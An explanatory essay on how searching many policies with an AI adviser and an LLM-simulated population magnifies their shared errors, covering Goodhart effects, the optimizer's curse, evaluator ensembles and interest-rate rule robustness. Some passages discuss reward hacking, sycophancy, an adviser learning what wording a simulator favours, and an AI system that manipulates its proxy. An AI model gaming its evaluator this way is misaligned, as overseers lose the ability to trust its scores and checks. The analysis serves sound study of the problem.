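# How searching for the best policy magnifies errors shared by AI advisers and simulated populations

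## How an AI adviser and a simulated population come to share mistakes

An AI adviser is an AI system that proposes, compares and recommends policies. A simulated population, or simulator, is a set of model-driven agents or respondents whose reactions stand in for those of real people. Both usually run on large language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of it and, after further training, can answer questions or play a role. Using both, a government or a campaign can try out hundreds of policies in an afternoon without asking any citizens. But the simulator makes mistakes, and a search for the highest-rated policy tends to find policies that the simulator overrates. If the adviser makes the same mistakes, it is unlikely to catch them.

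### The loop, in a city choosing a housing subsidy

Suppose a city has $40 million a year for housing subsidies. It could give low-income tenants a monthly voucher, pay developers for each affordable flat, help first-time buyers with their deposits, or try something nobody in the housing department has thought of. The department asks an AI adviser what to do.

The adviser drafts a policy, such as a voucher of $300 a month for households below a certain income, and submits it to the simulated population. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) describes one way to build such a population. Pollitics, a virtual polling platform, generates individuals from official demographic statistics and puts the user's question to each of them separately through a language model. The paper also describes a French tool for monitoring local economies, with about 100,000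 "digital twins" spread over 570 communes around Lyon, Saint-Étienne and Roanne. Our city uses 5,000 simulated residents, each with an age, an income and a household, who read the draft and rate it from 0 to 100. A program averages the ratings. The adviser reads the average and the residents' complaints, changes the draft (a higher income limit, a shorter form) and resubmits it. After many rounds, it recommends the draft that scored highest.

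Official statistics determine who is in the simulated population, but a language model supplies people's reactions, such as how a 34-year-old renter with two children responds to a voucher. A simulated city can therefore match the census exactly and still be wrong about the policy. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulated focus groups for political parties, makes the related point that a synthetic population with the right ages and incomes cannot show how information spreads through a community if it leaves out who knows whom.

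### Shared error and separate error

The true value of a policy is how good it would be for the real population, by the standard the user cares about. Suppose the city's standard is the average rating that actual residents would give the voucher after living with it for three years, and that this would be 58. Suppose also that the simulated residents rate it 66. This simulated score equals the true value plus an error of 8 points.

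Suppose 5 of those 8 points come from assuming that every household entitled to the voucher will claim it. In the real city, some households never hear of it, and others can't find a landlord who will take it. The other 3 points arise because the simulator contains too many renters. The adviser, asked for its own estimate before it sees any scores, gives 62. It makes the same assumption about claims, which adds 5 points, and misreads one of the costs, which subtracts 1.

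The 5 points are shared error, meaning error found in both the simulator and the adviser's own judgement. The simulator's other 3 points and the adviser's minus 1 point are separate errors.

An adviser that compares the simulator's estimate with its own finds a gap of 4 points. That gap comes entirely from their separate errors, because the shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If both systems had overrated claims by 30 points instead of 5, the gap would still be 4. So when the adviser and simulator agree, the city can infer that their separate errors are probably small, but it can't infer anything about the error they share.

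How much damage an error does depends on search strength, meaning how hard the city selects. The simplest measure of search strength is the number of candidates, n. Drawing n drafts and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-n. If a developer instead trains the adviser to write high-scoring drafts, there is no obvious number to count, so researchers use KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far optimization has moved the distribution of drafts from its starting point. On either measure, a stronger search usually leaves a bigger gap between the winner's simulated score and its true value. This gap is called the overstatement, and it is 8 points for the voucher.

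### Four routes to the same mistake

A model's lineage is its pretraining data, base model, fine-tuning data and developer. When two models' lineages overlap, the same mistake can reach both in at least four ways. Researchers have observed some of the faults below in simulated people, but the claim that an adviser shares them is an inference from how developers build these systems.

Web text is probably the most common source of shared mistakes. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text that comes largely from the internet. Harvard's Ash Center describes the resulting models as trained to recapitulate what millions of real people have written. But people write about some experiences much less than others. Official pages explain what a voucher offers and who qualifies, while households that give up partway through the application seldom post about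 it. Two companies that share no code or staff can train on much the same pages, and both can end up with a model that overestimates how many households will claim the voucher.

A shared base model links the adviser and the residents more tightly. The base model is what pretraining produces, before a developer adapts it to a particular use. In the cheapest set-up, the adviser and all 5,000 residents are one model under different instructions, and instructions seem to change a model's voice more readily than its assumptions. Novelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Taubenfeld and co-authors had GPT-based agents debate politics from opposing ideological camps. The agents kept to the model's default social norms, and the debates did not look like arguments between real partisans. If a prompt can't shift something that visible, I wouldn't expect it to shift a less obvious assumption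 about who fills in forms.

Training one model on another's outputs passes mistakes on more directly. Simulating thousands of residents with a top model is expensive, so a developer may train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The training penalises the smaller model for every departure from the larger one, even where the larger one is wrong, so it rewards copying mistakes. Mistakes can also pass from the simulator to the adviser. If the city fine-tunes its adviser on past drafts and their simulated scores, the adviser picks up the simulator's quirks. The surplus of renters, a separate error worth 3 points in the example, then becomes a shared error. Repeating this fine-tuning gradually removes the disagreements between adviser and simulator that could have exposed such errors.

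The last route is similar preference training. After pretraining, developers commonly have raters compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If two developers' raters have similar tastes, their models can learn to respond in similar ways even when the base models differ. Novelli and colleagues warn that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree and please, may fill simulated groups with moderate, agreeable views and so produce an artificial consensus. Simulated homeowners beside a planned block of subsidised flats might voice measured concern where real ones would pack the council chamber. An adviser with the same training could easily rate the simulated reaction as realistic.

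Buying the adviser and the simulator from different companies therefore helps less than one might hope. The two usually won't share a base model, but they will still share web training text and perhaps their raters' tastes. How much error they still have in common has to be measured, and the most direct measurements come from models that grade other models' work.

### Four ways a search goes wrong

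In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four such effects. For the city, the goal is true value and the proxy is the simulated score.

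Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Suppose the adviser drafts 200 vouchers that differ only in their income limits and are all about equally good. The top-scoring voucher probably ranks first because the simulator's error happened to raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this happens even when the error has no bias, and that it affects every inexact measure.

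*Embedded Agency* (2019), which restates the four effects, suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to correct, using Bayesian estimation. The city would move a high score towards the average of all the drafts, and move it further the noisier the scores are. This remedy is sound, but the city must know how noisy its scores are. If it estimates the noise from how often the simulator and adviser disagree, it misses the errors they share and corrects too little.

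Extremal Goodhart arises when the search leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. The simulator may be quite accurate about vouchers of $200 or $400 a month, because those sizes appear in the text it learned from. Bigger vouchers score better, so the search arrives at $2,000 a month for a small number of families. At that size the old pattern may fail because a rough approximation no longer holds, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. It may also fail because the city has run out of vacant flats and extra money only pushes up rents, which they call a change in regime. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate. An adviser with the same lineage as the simulator learned from text about the same ordinary vouchers,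 so it is likely to extrapolate in the same direction.

A longer search can either waste effort or do harm, depending on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, where it is harmful. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails make harm more likely. If the simulator occasionally gives a very bad scheme a 95, a long enough search will find it.

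Causal Goodhart occurs when whoever is choosing a policy changes something that correlates with a good outcome but doesn't cause it. Suppose that well-run housing departments tend both to design good schemes and to describe their consultations with tenants at length. The simulator has learned this correlation, so it gives higher scores to drafts with a long passage on consultation. The adviser then adds such a passage to every draft, which raises the scores without changing the subsidy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for reward models, which predict which outputs people prefer. If long answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

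Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four types of Goodhart effect that needs a strategic opponent with its own goals. A landlords' association might learn which simulator the city uses, test its proposals on it, and submit a draft that scores well but contains a loophole worth millions to its members. If the adviser and the simulator share a lineage, wording that gets past the simulator is also more likely to get past the adviser.

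An AI system could in principle be the opponent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set that possibility aside because the 2022 models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones. Its reason for doing so is therefore little reassurance about an adviser in 2026.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this classification, objecting that "adversarial" covers too much to be a useful category and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, but the regressional effect is still the one to expect first in a city with a simulator, because it can occur without an opponent, an unusual policy or a misunderstanding of causes.

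### Present use by governments and parties

Governments have good reason to want cheap, early warning that a policy may fail. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion probation reform that the UK Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Probation staff had objected beforehand, so a lack of warning was only part of the problem.

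Singapore has gone some way towards a tool of this kind, though for messages rather than policies. *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026 by GovTech, the government's technology agency, describes an app called Echo. A public officer pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans describe how they might react. GovTech based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups. That should reduce the error on subjects the groups discussed, and it means the personas draw partly on data that an ordinary adviser lacks.

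The team tested Echo on a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that co-funds raises for lower-wage workers over three years. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost and regulatory burden. A "critical intellectual" persona questioned the policy rather than its wording, asking what would change structurally once the three years ended. GovTech Singapore presents such replies as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officers to use them to sharpen focus groups with real people.

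Less is documented about political parties' use of simulated focus groups. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) presents them as something campaigns will come to use. Novelli and colleagues' paper advises on when parties may use the technique, and its worked scenario features an invented party. The paper allows loosely grounded personas for internal brainstorming, calls for calibration against real people where mistakes would have serious consequences, and rules out simulation as a substitute for observing voters form their views together. Pollsters have published more about their own use. *Marginal Moments* describes how Ipsos showed candidates' statements to AI personas during a UK general election, after which four in five of the personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Ipsos thought the personas most useful for early creative work.

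Results like these can also be reported without being identified as simulated. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, the US outlet Axios ran an article citing "findings" on trust in doctors and nurses from the startup Aaru, which turned out to be computer simulations with no real respondents.

### One draft or many

When an officer tests a single draft in Echo, the personas' replies may be wrong, but the officer didn't choose the draft because of those errors. Unless the simulator is biased in one direction overall, it is as likely to underrate the draft as to overrate it. If the department runs 200 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the simulator is no less accurate than before, but it now tends to overrate the winner, because a draft it underrates rarely scores highest.

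Testing drafts can easily turn into searching for the one that tests best. GovTech says that recruiting people for focus groups and analysing what they say can take months, which limits how often an agency can test and refine a message. This delay also limits how extensively an agency can search, since no agency puts 200 drafts before human panels. An officer who revises and resubmits a draft to the app thirty times is searching too, even if the app never shows a score, because the officer stops when the personas stop objecting.

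Novelli and colleagues consider simulation well suited to "variant triage", the rapid comparison of many message options. In their scenario, the party compares three messages in simulation before live sessions with real swing voters. This is a mild search followed by a human check, but the same software could just as easily compare 3,000 messages. Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", the temptation to commission simulations until one gives the preferred result. Because only the simulations vary and the message stays fixed, results shopping can't find a better message. Keeping the most favourable of twenty runs still selects for error, just as keeping the best of twenty drafts does.

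## Choosing the best of many policies when errors are shared, with numbers

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the regressional effect with three projects that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst compares them using estimates whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who takes it at face value should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

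The disappointment shrinks slowly as the projects' true values move further apart, because the winner's rank then depends more on its true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that it is still 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. (The original simulation gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error.) In the second case, the analyst picks the right project 92% of the time but still overestimates its value on average.

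The city with its hundreds of voucher drafts has the same problem on a larger scale.

### A model of the search

The model below is an illustration. Its formulas follow from standard properties of the normal distribution, but its numbers are round figures for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real system. Write a draft's simulated score as

s = q + c + u

and the adviser's own judgement of the same draft as

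a = q + c + v

Here q is the draft's true value, c is the shared error, u is the simulator's separate error and v is the adviser's separate error. All four vary independently from draft to draft and follow normal distributions with an average of zero, so every figure is a distance from the average draft. A constant error would not change which draft wins. If the simulator added 5 points to every draft, the same draft would win, with its value overstated by 5 more points.

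The city draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest s. On average, the highest of n normal scores lies sd(s) · m(n) above the mean, where sd(s) is the standard deviation of the simulated scores and m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For normal variables, a draft's expected true value is a fixed fraction of its score, namely var(q) / var(s). Multiplying the two gives

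expected true value of the winner = (var(q) / sd(s)) · m(n)

and the rest of the winner's score is error:

expected overstatement = (var(c + u) / sd(s)) · m(n)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives an equivalent formula for any single evaluator that picks the best of many items, with best-of-n sampling as one example. The formulas for true value and overstatement both contain m(n), so the two grow together as the search gets longer. The overstatement depends on the total error, c + u, but not on how much of it the adviser shares, because the adviser hasn't done anything yet.

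If true values and the simulator's errors have equal variance, with var(q) = var(c + u) = 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. With 100 drafts, the winner scores 3.55 but is worth 1.77, so half of its apparent advantage over the average draft is error.

| Drafts searched | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true value | Adviser's estimate if it shares half the error |
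|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

In this Gaussian case, searching more drafts still raises the winner's true value. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 roughly doubles it, so a city that was going to adopt one of the drafts anyway does better with the longer search.

The overstatement causes harm when the city compares the winner with something it measured differently. Suppose one unit in the model is 10 points on the city's 0-to-100 scale and the average draft is worth 50. The best of 100 drafts then scores about 85 but is worth about 68. If the city already runs a scheme that its actual tenants rate at 70, it will probably replace that scheme with a worse one.

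### Asking the adviser to check the winner

A careful city would ask the adviser for its own estimate of the winner before switching. The adviser's separate error v has nothing to do with why this draft won, so it averages zero. The shared error c does, because it helped the draft win. The adviser's expected estimate is

((var(q) + var(c)) / sd(s)) · m(n)

With 100 drafts, this comes to 1.77 if the adviser shares none of the simulator's error variance, 2.66 if it shares half and 3.55 if it shares all of it. On average, an adviser with no shared error would put the winner at its true value, 68 on the city's scale, and advise keeping the existing scheme. One that shares half would put it at 77 and advise switching. In this example, sharing about 13% of the error variance is enough to make the average recommendation wrong.

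The part of the overstatement that the check misses is

shared fraction · (var(c + u) / sd(s)) · m(n)

so the shared fraction multiplies a term that grows with search. If the adviser shares half the error, the check misses 0.54 with 10 drafts, 0.89 with 100 and 1.15 with 1,000. A pair of models that passed a test on a small search could therefore miss about twice as much on a large one, although neither model had changed.

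Half of the variance in scores is error, so the Bayesian correction, which Smith and Winkler also recommended, would halve every score here. A city that estimated the error from how much the simulator and adviser disagree would miss the part they share. If their errors are equally large and half shared, the city would shrink the winner's score only from 3.55 to 2.66. The adviser's estimate is also exactly 2.66, so the corrected score and the adviser's estimate would appear to confirm each other.

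A check by a second model can fail even when that model learned from separate data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with a simple case. A treatment can be any size from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises in a straight line until close to the maximum size, then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data and picks the treatment with the highest predicted benefit, which is the largest one. If the drop starts at 0.9, the predicted benefit is 95% of the best achievable benefit, but the real benefit is zero. A second analyst who fits the same kind of line to new data will get the same result and endorse the same treatment.

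The line in this example fits well on average because it is badly wrong only over a small range of sizes. So a model's accuracy on past policies is weak evidence that it is accurate about the policy a search picks. Bastani and colleagues also show that models flexible enough to represent the truth can fail in a similar way, because the usual safeguards against overfitting bias their predictions where data are sparse.

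Their simulation of assigning refugees to cities suggests how large the effect could be. They designed it so that no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. The standard method, which uses a model to estimate the benefits of the chosen assignments, still produced an estimated gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, made with the same kind of method, range from 22% to 75%. The original method could therefore have produced estimates of that size even if there had been no gains. The reported gains may still be real, and one of the teams has since developed estimates that don't rely on a model to fill in unseen outcomes.

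Researchers often evaluate a policy with the same model they used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimized against. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on separate data, and all 53 used the same family of models for optimization and evaluation.

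### When the adviser also writes the drafts

So far we have not said where the drafts come from. In practice the adviser writes them, and it tends to write drafts it thinks are good. We can represent this by supposing that the adviser favours each possible draft in proportion to exp(βa), where β measures how strongly its judgement affects what it proposes, and β = 0 means no effect.

This form comes from the theory of how developers train language models. Training commonly rewards a model for outputs that score well and penalises it for moving away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem, which multiplies the probability of each output by a weight, exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the size of the penalty. So β corresponds to 1/λ,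 and a weaker penalty means a larger β. The paper then proves that the resulting change in any other score equals the covariance between that score and these weights under the starting model.

With normal distributions, that covariance reduces to β times the covariance between the other score and a. Applying it to the city is again an illustration. The simulator's error, c + u, has only c in common with the adviser's judgement, so the simulator overrates the adviser's drafts by

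β · var(c)

on average, before anyone has selected anything. True value rises as well, by β · var(q). The spread of scores stays the same, so the effects of selecting the best of n simply add to these.

If β = 1 and the adviser's errors are as large as the simulator's and half shared, the average draft is worth 1 more than before, and the simulator overrates it by 0.5. The best of 100 such drafts scores 5.05 and is worth 2.77. This policy is better than the one the same search found earlier, which was worth 1.77, but the simulator's overstatement has grown from 1.77 to 2.27.

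The check has become less useful. The adviser now writes drafts that also benefit from its own separate errors, which raises its estimate of the winner to 4.66. The gap between the simulator and the adviser falls from 0.89 to 0.39 while the overstatement grows, so a city that took closer agreement as a sign of progress would be mistaken.

Real advisers will depart from the exp(βa) rule. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three common training methods with the theoretical optimum on writing summaries and giving safe answers, all three fell well short of it, though best-of-n came close. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in a particular trained model.

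### When a longer search makes things worse

The steady rise in true value depends on the errors having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one draft in a hundred contains wording that earns a bonus from the simulator, and that these bonuses are so large and varied that they outweigh everything else. If any such drafts turn up, the one with the largest bonus wins, and it is worth no more than an average draft. With the other numbers unchanged, the winner's expected true value is 0.98 with 10 drafts, peaks at about 1.08 with a little over 20, falls to 0.65 with 100 and is practically zero with 1,000. Experiments on reward models have also found that true quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, though not necessarily for this reason.

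Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. A distribution has heavy tails if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of true value, and the search keeps only drafts that score above a threshold, which rises without limit. If the error has heavy enough tails, and much heavier tails than true value does, the average true value of the remaining drafts falls back to the average of all drafts, so the search ends up no better than a random pick. If the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining drafts instead grows without limit.

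This is because a very high score under heavy-tailed error is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a good policy with a moderate error. With normal errors, a very high score most likely comes partly from the policy's true value and partly from error, so the winner in the first model was still worth half its score.

Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if the score has heavy tails, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting point arbitrarily small. It can do this by behaving almost exactly as before but, on rare occasions, producing a vastly overrated output.

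The available evidence on whether real scoring models have heavy-tailed errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens (fragments of text that language models process), the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring nonsense. If a policy gave the best string from that search in 1% of its responses, this would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

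However, these were reward models for chat answers, and the team could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A population of 5,000 simulated residents may not have the same tails. Kwa and colleagues also think that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

Shared lineage matters a great deal when errors have heavy tails. If only the simulator mistakenly gives a bonus for odd wording, the adviser's estimate will be far below the winning score, and even a crude check will catch the error. If the adviser shares the error, the search will end on a policy to which both systems give the same enormous score.

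A search can also do harm without any freak errors if the score leaves out something that people value and that competes for the same money. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes, a combined limit on them, and an optimizer whose objective covers only some of them. In its example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

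Suppose, for illustration, that the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, its objective improves at every step. The total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, lower than at the start, when diversity and well-being reach zero and revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each.

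Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a state, every attribute it ignores ends up at its minimum. They also identify two conditions that together guarantee that optimizing any incomplete objective of this kind eventually does harm. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

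The city's $40 million is a limit of this sort. If simulated residents rate only the voucher, a search may raise the scores by cutting inspections of damp and unsafe flats to pay for larger vouchers. Early cuts may be worthwhile, but later ones won't be, and the scores will keep rising because no simulated resident falls ill from the damp. In the terms of the earlier model, the error now grows as the true value falls. An adviser that considers inspections can stop this, but one that learned from text similar to the simulation's may overlook them too.

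The model has two remedies. One is to forbid the optimizer to change any attribute outside its objective, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. This requires someone to know what those attributes are, or some way to limit all side effects at once. The other is to let people revise the objective at short intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. For the city, that would mean searching in small steps and asking real tenants between steps what has got worse. In the model, this second remedy works only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.

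### Adding more advisers

A natural response is to ask several models and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far this helps when a search selects against the average. They assume that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If v is the variance of the averaged error (or, for errors that aren't normal, a corresponding measure of their spread), the expected overstatement of the best of n candidates is at most

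√(2 · v · log n)

plus any constant error that all candidates have in common. The loss from picking the wrong candidate is at most twice the square-root term.

These are upper limits, and the actual values can be well below them. For the city's 100 drafts with v = 1, the limit on overstatement is 3.03, and the exact figure was 1.77. The limit on the loss is 6.07, but the winner is worth only about 0.7 less than the best draft. Afrin and Shihab checked their limits in 120 artificial settings with normal errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit. The limits are loose because they also hold when the candidates' errors are not normal or not independent of each other.

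The result extends to a search that learns as it goes, such as an adviser that revises each draft in response to the residents' complaints. But after every round of revision, the errors must still average zero and have tails no heavier than before. An adviser that has learned what kind of text gets favorable responses from the simulator will tend to violate that condition.

If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ between them, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging

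J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, two judges are worth 1.33, five are worth 1.67, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

In the city's example, suppose the simulator and adviser have equally large errors, half of them shared. Choosing the policy with the highest average of their two scores, instead of the highest simulator score, raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 1.90 and cuts the overstatement from 1.77 to 1.42. Adding unlimited advisers with the same shared error would raise the true value only to 2.05 and cut the overstatement only to 1.02. Arbuzov computes a similar limit for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. A single judge overstates the winner by 2.09 on the paper's scale. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce this to 0.66, but ten whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges cannot bring it below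 0.89.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a matching conclusion about training. As the number of reward models in an average grows, the trained model approaches the one that would result from training only on what their scores have in common. If that common part is biased, the trained model inherits the bias.

Afrin and Shihab's audit of real reward models found that four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In a further test on school mathematics problems, averaging five judges reduced overstatement and led to slightly better answers being selected than with single judges. None of the more elaborate ways of combining them selected detectably better answers than the plain average.

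### Why the error needs outside evidence

Afrin and Shihab prove that the city can't estimate the shared error from its scores without further assumptions. For any set of scores, they add an amount h to each draft's true value and subtract h from every judge's error on that draft, where h can differ between drafts but averages zero across them. Every score stays the same, and so does every disagreement between judges.

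The city could get the same data whether tenants will love the winning voucher, as the models predict, or will hardly use it and all the models are making the same mistake. No statistic that uses only the models' scores can distinguish these cases. Further assumptions can help, for instance about how the shared error arises, but the answer is then only as reliable as those assumptions.

The evidence has to come from outside, from a separate measurement of true quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A small survey of real tenants could serve as one. But a survey has errors too, and if the city subtracts the survey's result from every model's score, the survey's error enters every difference and looks exactly like an error that all the models share. With a noisy survey, the city could conclude that its models share a serious fault when they don't.

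Two anchors can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. Suppose the city has both a tenant survey and take-up figures from a pilot, converted to the same scale. For each draft, it subtracts the survey result from the models' average score, then does the same with the pilot result. It then calculates the covariance of the two differences across drafts. Each anchor's error appears in only one of the differences, so neither contributes to the covariance on average. The covariance therefore estimates the variance of the error in the models' average score, including the shared error that disagreement among the models doesn't reveal.

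Afrin and Shihab tested the use of two anchors in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. As they made the anchors noisier, the estimate from a single anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

The method worked less well on real data, when Afrin and Shihab applied a version of it to school mathematics problems, using the exact answer as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. They wanted a guaranteed upper limit on the error, which requires adding an allowance for the small sample. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. The resulting limits were valid but uninformative, because they were no tighter than what the range of the scoring scale already implied. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

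The need for independent anchors is at least as hard to meet. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors, and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Housing policy is closer to an open-ended question, and it has no answer key. The anchors would have to come from real tenants, and each pair would require measuring the outcomes of two policies. The allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a city would need roughly 3,000 pairs even if it accepted an allowance of 0.1, which is still a very large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

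## Interest-rate rules tuned to one economic model and tested in others

Economists searched for the best policy in simulations decades before anyone used a language model to simulate citizens. A central bank can't test hundreds of interest-rate policies on a real country, so its economists test them in a mathematical model of the economy. Rival models disagree about how people form expectations and how quickly prices change. From the late 1990s, several of these economists took the policy that worked best in one model and ran it in the others. These tests show how far a policy's success depends on the model used to choose it, though they can't reveal the policy's true value, because the second model only stands in for the real economy.

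### Tuning a rule inside a model

A policy rule is a formula that sets a central bank's short-term interest rate from a few economic measurements. The economist John Taylor proposed the best-known one in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 · (inflation − 2) + 0.5 · output gap

The first 2 is an assumed long-run interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target, both in percent. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% below that level, the rule sets the interest rate at 6.5%.

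To optimize a rule, economists replace the fixed coefficients with unknown ones and usually add the previous quarter's interest rate. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, use this form, which leaves out the constants:

i(t) = ρ · i(t−1) + (1 − ρ) · π(t) + α · π(t) + β · y(t)

Here i is the interest rate, π is average inflation over four quarters and y is the output gap. The smoothing coefficient ρ sets how much the interest rate depends on its value in the previous quarter. With ρ = 0, the bank sets the rate afresh each quarter. With ρ = 1, it adjusts the previous quarter's rate up or down, which economists call a first-difference rule.

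The search looks for the coefficients that give the lowest loss:

L = var(π) + λ · var(y) + φ · var(Δi)

The loss is high if inflation, output or the interest rate swings widely, and the weights λ and φ show how much the bank minds each kind of swing. A model of this type is a set of equations with random shocks every quarter. The economist adds the rule to the equations, solves them, and calculates the long-run variances and the loss. A hill-climbing program then changes the rule's coefficients and repeats the calculation until the loss stops falling. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, needed hundreds or thousands of solutions to trace the best rules of one type in one model. In the larger models, each solution took about five minutes.

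The size of the shocks differs between models, so raw losses are hard to compare across them. Economists therefore measure a rule's loss relative to the lowest loss achievable in the same model. Levin and Williams would call a rule satisfactory if its loss is 25% or even 50% above that minimum, and unacceptable if it is much more than 100% above. For comparison, they report that with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the actual US loss in the turbulent 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s.

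### One rule in three economies

Levin and Williams used three small models of the US economy. In the forward-looking model, spending and prices depend on what people expect. People have rational expectations, meaning that they are right on average because they know both the model and the central bank's interest-rate rule. In the backward-looking model, built by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, inflation and output depend only on past inflation, output and interest rates. The third model is a mix that combines rational expectations with household spending habits that change slowly.

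The table shows how far each optimized rule's loss exceeded the best achievable in each model, again with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5.

| Rule tuned to | In the forward-looking model | In the mixed model | In the backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model (ρ = 1.5) | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model (ρ = 0.9) | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model (ρ = 0.1) | 50% | 32% | 1% |

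"Unstable" means that any shock sets off swings that grow without limit, so the loss is infinite. With ρ = 1.5, every rise in the interest rate leads to a bigger one unless inflation or output falls. In the forward-looking model they fall quickly, because people foresee the later rises and cut their spending at once, so the bank rarely has to make those rises. In the backward-looking model people don't foresee them, and a change in interest rates has its peak effect only after several years. Meanwhile the rule keeps pushing rates up. By the time spending falls, rates are far too high, and the rule then overshoots in the other direction.

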